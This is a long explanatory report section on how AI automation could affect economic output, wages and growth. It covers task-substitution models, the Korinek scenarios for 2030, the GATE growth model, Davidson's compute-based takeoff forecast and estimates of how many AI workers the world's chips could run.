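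Economists describe the strength of bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma). If a task becomes 1% cheaper than the others, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the others. With σ near 0, they need all tasks in fixed proportions, as in the 100-task economy in the previous section. With σ at 0.5, more of one task makes up only poorly for a shortage of another. With σ at 1 or above, making even one task infinitely productive would make total output infinite. This is one reason Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider values below 1 more natural.

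### A model with many tasks

Imagine an economy with many equally important tasks and a fixed number of workers, spread evenly, who can do any of them. Each task starts with an output of 1. If σ is 0.5, total output follows a simple rule:

*1 ÷ total output = average over all tasks of (1 ÷ output of the task)*

Total output therefore also starts at 1. Now AI makes half of the tasks nearly free. Their output becomes enormous, so each adds almost nothing to the average. The workers move to the other half and double its output, so each of those tasks adds 1/2. The average is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and total output is 4.

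For any automated share β, the remaining tasks make up a share 1 − β, and each gets 1/(1 − β) times as many workers as before. The average is (1 − β) × (1 − β), so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − β)². For other values of σ, the rule uses a power of each task's output. With r = (1 − σ)/σ:

*total output = [average of (output of the task)^(−r)]^(−1/r)*

The free tasks again drop out, and the rest contribute (1 − β) × (1 − β)^r. Raising this to the power −1/r gives the general result:

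*output rises by a factor of (1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ))*

If the displaced workers cannot move to the remaining tasks, those tasks keep their old output of 1, so the average is 1 − β and the factor is (1 − β)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

| What happens to the displaced workers | σ | 20% of tasks free | 50% free | 90% free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They move to the remaining tasks | 0.5 | 1.56 times | 4 times | 100 times |
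| They move | 0.3 | 1.38 | 2.7 | 27 |
| They move | near 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 10 |
| They stay idle | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 10 |
| They stay idle | 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| They stay idle | near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They move, but the supply of capital is fixed | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

If workers move to the tasks that remain, each halving of those tasks multiplies output by the same factor, which is 4 with σ at 0.5 and 2 with σ near 0. Going from 90% to 95% automated therefore raises output by the same proportion as going from 0% to 50%. Later shares add far more output in absolute terms. With σ at 0.5, automating the first tenth of tasks adds 23% of the original output, while going from 80% to 90% adds 75 times the original output.

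If workers can't move to the remaining tasks and σ is near 0, automating less than 100% of tasks adds almost nothing to output, because the remaining tasks produce no more than before. Retraining and hiring therefore matter more when bottlenecks are strong.

The model is drastically simplified. In the model, AI is free and unlimited, all workers are interchangeable, and nobody invents new tasks. It also leaves out capital and physical work, and both omissions inflate the gains.

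The last row of the table assumes that tasks done by capital (buildings and machines) receive 40% of income and that the supply of capital never grows. Output then grows only 2.5-fold when AI takes over 90% of the work people do, and barely more at 100%. The 100-fold gain requires factories, power stations and vehicles to multiply too, which would take years of investment.

Physical work limits how high β can go. On the invented island from the first section, cognitive tasks earn 80% of wages, so automating all cognitive work makes β 80%. With σ at 0.5 and workers who can all switch to physical labour, the rise in output is finite, at 25-fold. Automating 20% of the cognitive work makes β 16%, and output rises by 42%, compared with 56% if β were 20%.

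### Why cheap tasks shrink as a share of spending

With σ below 1, firms spend a smaller share of their money on a task as it gets cheaper. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks 100 times cheaper than the other half, and σ is 0.5. Firms then use ten times as much of the cheap tasks as of the others, at a hundredth of the price. Spending on the cheap tasks falls from 50% of the total to 9%, about a tenth of what firms spend on the rest.

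This is Baumol's effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Jones (2025) says growth depends less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. As automated tasks become cheap, most spending goes to the tasks AI can't do, so improving the cheap tasks further hardly matters, while automating an expensive one matters a great deal.

Computers have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew. This is good evidence that σ has been below 1 for what computers do, but AI also takes on new kinds of tasks, which pushes its share of income up.

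Bottlenecks also limit what better software could add. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of US GDP. If AI did everything that software does now with infinite productivity, and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5. Making cognitive labour that accounts for a third of GDP infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. The gain would be 50% with σ at 0.5, and GDP would more than triple with σ at 0.75.

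These figures, including the gain of "less than a fifth" from automating a third of the work, assume that the displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining jobs, doubling the labour there, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be about 48%.

Nobody has measured σ for AI. Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for labour overall. They argue that these studies give an upper limit on σ, because their estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines. One review of these studies gives an average of 0.3, while more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that some published estimates of substitution between tasks are below 1 and others are above it.

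Uncertainty about σ matters far more for late shares than for early ones. If workers move to the remaining tasks, automating 20% of tasks raises output by 38% when σ is 0.3 and by 75% when it is 0.6. Automating 90% raises output about 27-fold when σ is 0.3 and about 300-fold when it is 0.6.

### Weak links inside a firm

Bottlenecks also occur within a single job. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a table of numbers used in statistics and engineering. A computer can do this almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Economists call such tasks weak links because they limit how much the whole job can produce.

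*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, even though nearly everything else worked. In the model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, and when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the rest.

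For example, suppose an analyst spends two hours each on collecting data, analysing it and writing a report. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the report's value is the three qualities multiplied together, so it is worth 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. AI then takes over the data collection and does it as well as she did. She now has three hours for each of the other tasks, and the report is worth 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. The work she keeps has become more valuable, although an exposure rating would show a third of her work as lost.

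If the AI collected data only 40% as well as she did, the report would be worth 0.8 × 3 × 3 = 7.2. That is less than before, so the firm would do better without the AI even if it were free. Real reports don't improve in proportion to the hours spent on them, so the example exaggerates both effects.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise when a firm automates part of a job, and that exposure measures which just add up tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace. They also find that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so a firm may have to automate several together or none. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that when a firm lets AI run a chain of consecutive steps without a person in between, the gains from better AI are not proportional to the improvement. For a chain of ten steps, raising each step's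 success rate from 90% to 99% raises the whole chain's success rate from 35% to 90%.

Which tasks AI automates can matter as much as how many. Automating 10% of tasks could free whole teams if those tasks make up a few complete processes, but may save little if they are scattered across every job and each still needs a person before and after it.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published the most detailed recent model of this kind, which they built for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research body. It calculates US output, wages and unemployment up to the start of 2030 from assumptions about AI. Its three scenarios are illustrations, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

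The model distinguishes between a task, such as reviewing contracts, and each occasion on which somebody does it. Three inputs matter most for output:

- the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, weighted by pay
- the share of those tasks, counted by occasion, for which people actually use AI
- how much AI lowers the cost on each of those occasions.

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of all work for which people use AI. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put the first at 14%, based on records of work with Claude, and the second at 10%, based on government surveys of firms. People therefore used AI for about 1.4% of all work. The 2030 values are assumptions, although the first input stays within the range of Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings.

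| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks for which people use AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost where they use it | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of that use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
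| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in GDP over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The TFP gains are slightly smaller than the cost-saving formula predicts, because with σ at 0.5 the automated tasks make up a smaller share of total spending as they get cheaper. GDP rises much more than the formula predicts, because AI makes capital more profitable, so firms invest more. In the substantial scenario, capital receives about 40% of income and the capital stock is 13.8% larger, which adds roughly 5.5% to output on top of the 3.1% from TFP. Higher unemployment offsets a little of this gain.

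How quickly investors can supply that capital is therefore a major uncertainty. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain is 21% if capital responds weakly and 43% if investors supply any amount at today's return. The average wage ranges from 9% below its level without AI to 30% above it. For the main results, Korinek and colleagues assume more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They consider this reasonable because much of the capital is computing equipment, which the world market can finance and build in a year or two.

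In a $30 trillion economy, the three GDP gains come to about $0.5 trillion, $2.5 trillion and $10 trillion a year. Each percentage point of work for which people use AI is worth about $120 billion in the modest scenario, $210 billion in the substantial one and $320 billion in the extreme one. The value per point rises mainly because of the assumption that more capable AI saves more on every task, not because later shares are worth more than earlier ones, as in the simple task model.

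For the extreme scenario, the simple model with σ at 0.5 would double output, because 30% of all tasks become free. Korinek and colleagues get an increase of only about a third because, in their scenario, AI still costs almost half as much as the labour it replaces, the capital stock doesn't fully keep up, and many displaced workers are looking for jobs in 2030.

Bottlenecks have a larger effect on who gains. In the extreme scenario, wages in occupations that AI doesn't affect, such as construction, are 34% higher than without AI, because those workers are now the scarce ones. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower. Workers as a whole earn about the same as they would without AI, and nearly the whole gain goes to the owners of capital. Baumol's effect shifts spending towards the remaining human tasks, but this shift is smaller than the loss to workers when all the pay for automated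 tasks goes to the owners of the machines.

The model leaves out recessions, political resistance, catastrophic risks from AI and rapid progress in robotics. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because robotics could remove the physical bottlenecks their results depend on.

### Tasks AI can affect and tasks people use it for

Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) mixes up the first and third rows of the table when it describes AI as performing half of all knowledge work by 2030 in the substantial scenario. In that scenario AI can affect about half of knowledge work, but people use it for only about a fifth. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the right figures for use, which are 4%, 12% and nearly a third of tasks.

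The confusion is easy to make because the percentages have different bases. Cognitive occupations make up 62.4% of US employment in the model, and AI affects only their tasks, so dividing by 0.624 converts a share of all work into a share of cognitive work:

| Share of work in cognitive occupations | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can affect it | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| People use AI for it | 6% | 19% | 48% |

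Both rows include 48%. In the substantial scenario, it is the share of work AI could affect, and GDP rises by 8.3%. In the extreme scenario, it is the share of work people use AI for, and GDP rises by 32.4%. A headline about AI doing "half of cognitive work" could therefore refer to either scenario, although the GDP gain is about four times as large in the extreme one.

Davidson's 20% milestone is closer to the upper row because it concerns what organisations could automate. But neither row measures his share exactly, because AI can also affect a task by helping a worker with it, and his cognitive tasks include the thinking done in manual jobs.

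### Growth when AI output pays for more AI

In the Institute's model, the share of tasks that AI can affect follows a path chosen in advance. Epoch AI instead built a model in which economic growth pays for better AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, links three parts in a loop:

1. Investment in chips, data centres and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
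2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available to do them.
3. AI workers, people and capital together produce output, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of all present and future consumption. Tasks depend on each other, and the default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. Displaced workers either all move to other tasks or all leave work permanently.

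In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) run the model with its default settings and find that the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which economists in this debate call explosive, requires AI to automate 50% to 70% of tasks.

They then added three assumptions that should slow growth: AI companies receive only part of the benefit of their research and so invest too little, investors are unsure how much AI will ever be able to automate, and displaced workers never find other tasks. With all three included, the world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century. Explosive growth still occurs, but only around full automation.

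GATE's forecasts of timing and investment are hard to believe. Its default settings have the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but admit that they can't fully explain the gap. Since investment drives automation in GATE, an error in its investment forecast would make its growth rates wrong too. The 12% is therefore better evidence of the effects of rapid automation than of how fast automation will happen.

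### Strong bottlenecks or explosive growth?

Jones and Tonetti draw a much more cautious conclusion from history. They estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Most of the gain from automation came from moving tasks from people, who improved slowly, to machines, which improved quickly. If US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their TFP growth up to 2023.

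They then simulate the future, with automation and research each speeding up the other. In the March 2026 version of their paper, an economy that continues on its historical path grows by only 2.5% a year in 2075. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but in this simulation strong bottlenecks only delay explosive growth.

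The historical estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated minimum advantage of machines over people in US business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that this kind of model contains little specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that investment could expand, and no way for AI research in particular to accelerate itself. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

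The point about directed research is only partly convincing. Hospitals and schools have had a strong incentive to automate for decades, yet much of their work has proved difficult to automate, and Jones and Tonetti's historical data already include the results of those attempts. The omission of digital workers is more serious, but extra copies of them help only with tasks that AI can do. For example, a million AI programmers wouldn't relieve a shortage of nurses unless they could produce a machine that does nursing.

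Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) mainly objects that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It reports that a newer version of their paper has growth reaching 13% by then in the fastest case. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes Jones' work as a strong reason to expect modest effects on growth in the medium term, even if AI continues to improve very rapidly.

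The simple task model suggests that the pace of automation divides these forecasts more than the strength of bottlenecks does. The table shows average growth while AI takes over 30% of tasks, if workers move and capital keeps up:

| σ | Over 5 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (GATE's default) | 20% a year | 3% a year |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 11% a year | 1.7% a year |

Switching from one side's σ to the other's roughly doubles or halves growth, while shortening the time AI takes to automate the work from thirty years to five multiplies it more than sixfold. If the supply of capital stayed fixed, the 11% would fall to about 5%. Because speed matters more than σ here, even someone who accepts Jones and Tonetti's strong bottlenecks should expect exceptional growth if AI takes over a third of all work within a few years. If that takes a generation, growth should be fairly ordinary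 even with weak bottlenecks.

The effect of automated research is less settled. In the Institute's extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since their model doesn't let research lead to further automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, by Davidson and co-authors, in which progress in one field of technology helps others. In that model, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Korinek worked on both the Institute's paper and Davidson's, so the results differ more because of their assumptions than because they come from opposing camps.

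Growth can become explosive even if AI takes over the last tasks slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns new tasks from data the economy generates as it produces. In the model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly, but growth still becomes explosive once the economy can build up capital, while wages stagnate in the long run.

This outcome would change if people always had to do some tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which that share is 5%, with tasks such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity on the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6 if no workers move, and by about 72 if they all move to the remaining 5%. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they have left. Most of their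 examples involve physical work or personal contact, so AI that could do every task possible from a computer might still leave people some tasks until robots could do them.

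## Dating each share from the growth of computing power

The value of an automated share depends heavily on how fast AI reaches it. The growth models in the previous section mostly assume that speed, but Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy calculates it. He assumes that AI trained with more effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) can do more tasks, so he can use a forecast of effective compute to forecast the share AI could automate.

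### From training runs to shares of work

Davidson starts with an assumption about how much computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. His median is 10³⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication, which is about 300 billion times his figure for a large training run at the time. He then assumes that training AI able to readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks would have taken 10,000 times less computation, or 10³² operations. He considers any gap between 10-fold and 100-million-fold plausible.

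He interpolates for the shares in between. If the share rises evenly with each tenfold increase in computation, 10³³ operations are enough for 40% of tasks, 10³⁴ for 60% and 10³⁵ for 80%.

The rest of the model simulates how fast the largest training run grows:

*effective compute of the largest run = efficiency of the algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent*

An algorithm that gets the same result with half the operations counts as a doubling of effective compute. Davidson expected investment to surge once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, he expected worldwide spending on computing power to double about every three years and algorithms to double in efficiency every 2.2 years. He also expected computing power per dollar to double about every three years at first, and faster later. Together these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year,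 or 0.4 factors of ten.

Growth is faster for a few years, at about 0.7 factors of ten a year, because the largest run also takes up a rising fraction of the world's chips. That fraction eventually reaches a ceiling. Growth averages about half a factor of ten a year over the whole period, so crossing a gap of four factors of ten takes 8 years.

### How AI speeds up its own development

The estimate is 8 years if nobody uses AI to develop better AI. Suppose instead that AI able to do a share *f* of all tasks also does that share of AI research, while researchers concentrate on the rest. The speed of research is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*), as output is in the 100-task economy.

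As AI goes from 20% to 100%, the part left to people falls from 80% to nothing. The average is 40%, so the journey takes 40% of the time, or 3.2 years instead of 8. The same calculation gives a date for each share, in years after AI reaches 20%:

| Share AI could automate | Training computation | Without AI's help | With AI's help | With AI's help, if people alone need 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
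| 20% | 10³² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 10³³ | 2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 10³⁴ | 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 10³⁵ | 6 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The last column is close to Davidson's full model, which includes delays and bottlenecks that the simple version ignores. He finds that human investment alone would take about 12 years, and that automation shortens this about 2.5-fold, to roughly 5 years. In his model, AI also helps design chips and raises GDP, which pays for larger training runs.

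Most of the acceleration comes near the end. In Davidson's median results, the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 2.9 years a decade before full automation, and about every ten weeks in the final year. Even then, software research is limited by the computing power available for experiments, and chip research by equipment. He assumes that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment would speed up chip research about 100-fold and raise GDP about 6-fold. He calls these limits a wild guess.

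### From five years to three, and the year 2043

The 5-year figure uses Davidson's best guess for every input. To allow for uncertainty, he also ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and a tenth took more than 12.5 (or about 11, according to another passage of the same summary). These figures exclude runs in which AI doesn't reach 100% by 2100.

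The median is below 5 years for two reasons. First, Davidson rejected draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development. Draws that combined a large gap with an easy AGI implied this, so rejecting them lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and the time to about 4 years. Second, many runs made AI research easier to automate than other work, which removed about another year. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that when AI can automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it might already automate 40% of those in AI research and speed up that research 1.8-fold.

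The same runs gave a median date of 2043 for full automation. Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy forecast that Davidson built on, had a median of 2053. Both use nearly the same distribution for the computation AGI requires. Davidson's date is earlier mainly because he has AI speed up its own development and expects spending on the largest run to grow faster. His best-guess scenarios show how the date moves with the assumed requirement:

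| Computation needed to train AGI | Gap between 20% and 100% | Bio Anchors date | Davidson's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 1,000-fold | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 10,000-fold | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 1,000,000-fold | 2062 | 2050 |

These dates are very uncertain. A tenth of the runs reached full automation before 2030, and at least a tenth hadn't reached it by 2100. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10³¹, the median date moved to 2034 and the median time from 20% to 100% fell to 1.7 years. Subtracting the median time from the median date puts the 20% mark at about 2040 in the main version and 2032 in the faster one. Both results are approximate, since the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median difference.

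In his own forecast, Davidson kept the model's median of 3 years but widened the range, putting the 10th percentile at about four months and the 90th at 20 years. The short end allows for a sudden jump in capability, and the long end for practical delays.

### How weak the evidence for the gap is

In Davidson's sensitivity tests, the gap affects the speed of automation more than any other factor except the computation needed for AGI. With human investment alone, a 100-fold gap would take two or three years to cross, and a 100-million-fold gap would take nearly 18.

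Some of the evidence comes from language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2. After comparing what the two could do, Davidson guesses that two such jumps, or about a 100,000-fold increase in computation, might separate AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work from AI that could automate all of it. He also cites extrapolations in which future models master some language tests with about 10,000 times less computation than others require. He expects a larger gap for jobs because they vary more than language tests.

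Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. A tenfold larger brain is 24 such steps, or about 120 points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A tenfold larger AI model might need 100 times the training computation, so the gap would be about 100-fold. Comparing humans with chimpanzees, which have about a third as many synapses, gives a gap of only 10-fold. But a pattern among ordinary human brains is weak evidence about a brain ten times the size. Both comparisons also treat intelligence as a single scale, whereas AI can be far better than people at one task and useless at another. AI with such uneven abilities could automate a fifth of all work long before the rest.

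Davidson makes two further arguments. The first is that automating part of a job is awkward because someone has to reorganise the rest around it. AI that can take over 20% of tasks without much reorganisation may therefore be nearly good enough to take over whole jobs, which would narrow the gap. The second is that some tasks may require AI to learn from month-long projects instead of ten-second exercises. Each training example would then need roughly 100,000 times as much computation, and the gap would be wider than Davidson's best guess.

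His 10,000-fold figure is a compromise between these arguments. None of them rests on an observation of AI that can automate 20% of cognitive work, let alone 100%, and most depend on his impression of how capable a system would have to be. If the figure is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the simple 8-year answer changes by about two and a half years.

### Objections to the model

Davidson's formula treats better algorithms as interchangeable with more chips. Erdil, who has worked on measuring algorithmic progress, doubts that they are. He argues that most of the important innovations work only at large scale, and that researchers need a lot of computing power to discover them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, progress in algorithms would then slow too. Davidson's model partly allows for this by limiting software research when computing power for experiments is scarce, but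 it doesn't allow for algorithms that are useless in small systems and valuable in large ones.

Erdil also disputes that AI research is much easier to automate than other remote work, because a researcher's job involves far more than writing code and interpreting results. He gives only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for several months within a decade while the world's computing power no more than doubles. The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's staff handed research work to Claude very quickly in 2026, but in October Epoch AI still concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. The dispute has little effect on Davidson's median, which shifts by only about one year if research is assumed to be easier to automate, but it matters much more for the chance of a very fast transition.

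A million AI researchers would also not work a million times as fast as one, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Davidson includes a penalty for this and ranks it as the third most important input for the speed of the transition. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a July 2026 report that finds such limits could delay an explosive acceleration even after AI has automated research and development. If so, the last steps in the table would take longer than shown, because only they rely on a huge number of AI researchers.

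The model leaves out training data and the possibility that a war or trade ban interrupts the supply of chips. It also assumes that firms deploy AI as soon as it is capable and that people whose tasks AI has taken over move to other tasks immediately. Davidson concedes that data could slow progress if good data takes a long time to produce, or speed it up if data is quick to expand. He lengthens his estimates by about 30% to account for the practical frictions. He expects few delays inside AI companies and chip factories, where delays would slow AI progress most, because they don't face customers or much regulation.

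### Where these forecasts stand in 2026

Computing power has grown faster than Davidson assumed. He assumed that worldwide spending on it and computing power per dollar would each double about every three years, so the amount bought would double about every 18 months. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI forecast that the number of AI chips in use, about 20 million in August 2026, will double roughly every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold (0.7 factors of ten) a year since 2020, before counting improvements in algorithms.

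Part of this growth can't last. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand faster than the world's total supply of AI computing power because most of that supply still belongs to or serves others. Once the two companies use a much larger share, which may happen within a few years, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Davidson's model includes the same slowdown. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so making production grow faster would take dramatic economic changes.

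The rate of algorithmic progress is harder to settle, and it can move the date of the 20% mark by most of a decade. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. If algorithms had doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years since 2020, Davidson's conservative assumption about past progress, that run would equal 2 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms. This is 50,000 times short of his 20% mark. If that equivalent grew by half a factor of ten (about 3.2-fold) a year, AI would reach the mark in late 2034. If algorithms had instead improved fivefold every year, the same run would be about 60 times short. If that pace continued and computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, AI would reach the mark in early 2027.

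Those two faster rates come from *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa's model covers AI research and development, not the whole economy. It uses the same 1/(1 − *f*) rule as the table above, and the automated share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa assumes that AI could already automate between 25% and 50% of this work in January 2026. The median simulation passes 99% in 2032.

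Kwa's date is early because effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year, not because the gap is small. With the range of values in the note, going from 20% to 99% takes between about 8,000 and 80 billion times as much effective compute, so even the low end is close to Davidson's best guess of 10,000. At 13-fold a year, AI would cross Davidson's gap in 3.6 years even if growth didn't accelerate.

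Kwa deliberately kept the model simple, and wrote it partly in response to the AI Futures Model, a more detailed forecast with 33 inputs to Kwa's eight. In that model, changing one assumption about how quickly AI learns to handle longer tasks can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That is a strong conclusion, given that Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses. Kwa also names two key uncertainties, which are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks AI can automate. Forecasters therefore still lack a measurement of the second, which Davidson had to guess in 2023.

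### Whether there are enough chips to run the copies

Davidson's milestones also require enough computing power to run all the copies, and he expected there to be more than enough. A training run of 10³⁶ operations spread over four months performs about 10²⁹ operations a second. He assumes that running one AGI takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the same computing power could run about ten trillion of them. He thinks developers could use the surplus to let a weaker system think for longer, which might reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

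The surplus depends on AGI needing a lot of computation to train. If training takes only 10³¹ operations, the same calculation gives 100 million copies, far fewer than the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. An AI that needs less computation to train would probably also need less to run, but a shortage of copies is still most likely in the forecasts with the earliest dates.

Erdil expects AI to need a lot of computing power per worker. He uses a common estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of one H100, a leading Nvidia chip from 2022. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, equal to about 4 million brains. He calculates that $10 trillion a year of spending and continued improvement in chips could give AI about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years.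 He considers this a natural point to expect AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance.

Epoch AI used a different method in October 2025, based on tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 generated 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on software tasks GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, and that gives only 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by Erdil's figure for the brain gives about 100,000. (Epoch AI describes the two results as 500-fold apart, but its own numbers put the ratio nearer 70.)

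A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. An agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind Anthropic's Claude Code. The supply of fast memory limits chip production, so Li and Bye converted expected memory shipments into a number of Nvidia's GB300 chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. With today's most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the US has about 100 million knowledge workers.

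An agent never stops, so it works 168 hours a week, a little over four times as many as a full-time employee. The estimate therefore corresponds to about 33 to 167 million agents running at once. The agents clearly outnumber the US workforce only if they run on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro from China.

| Chips | Method | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre chips, end of 2024 | Brain's computing power | 4 million |
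| All AI chips, start of 2026 | Brain's computing power | 15 million |
| All AI chips, end of 2027, at recent growth | Brain's computing power | About 95 million |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | Tokens | 7 million |
| Chips produced 2025–2027, best models | Hours worked | 140–700 million |
| Chips produced 2025–2027, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hours worked | 8 billion |

The 2026 figure in the table comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and the figure for the end of 2027 extrapolates from it at one doubling every nine months.

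For the best models, the two methods roughly agree. Erdil's measure gives about 95 million brains for the end of 2027, well within the range of 33 to 167 million agents running at once. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using different dates, from counting the agents' nights and weekends, and from comparing AI with different groups, since Erdil uses all 8 billion people on Earth while Li and Bye use US workers. If the total computing power of AI chips doubled every nine months, it would match that of the world's human brains around the end of 2032 and be ten times as large by 2035, a decade before Erdil's date. That would require chip production to keep growing at a rate Erdil did not expect to last.

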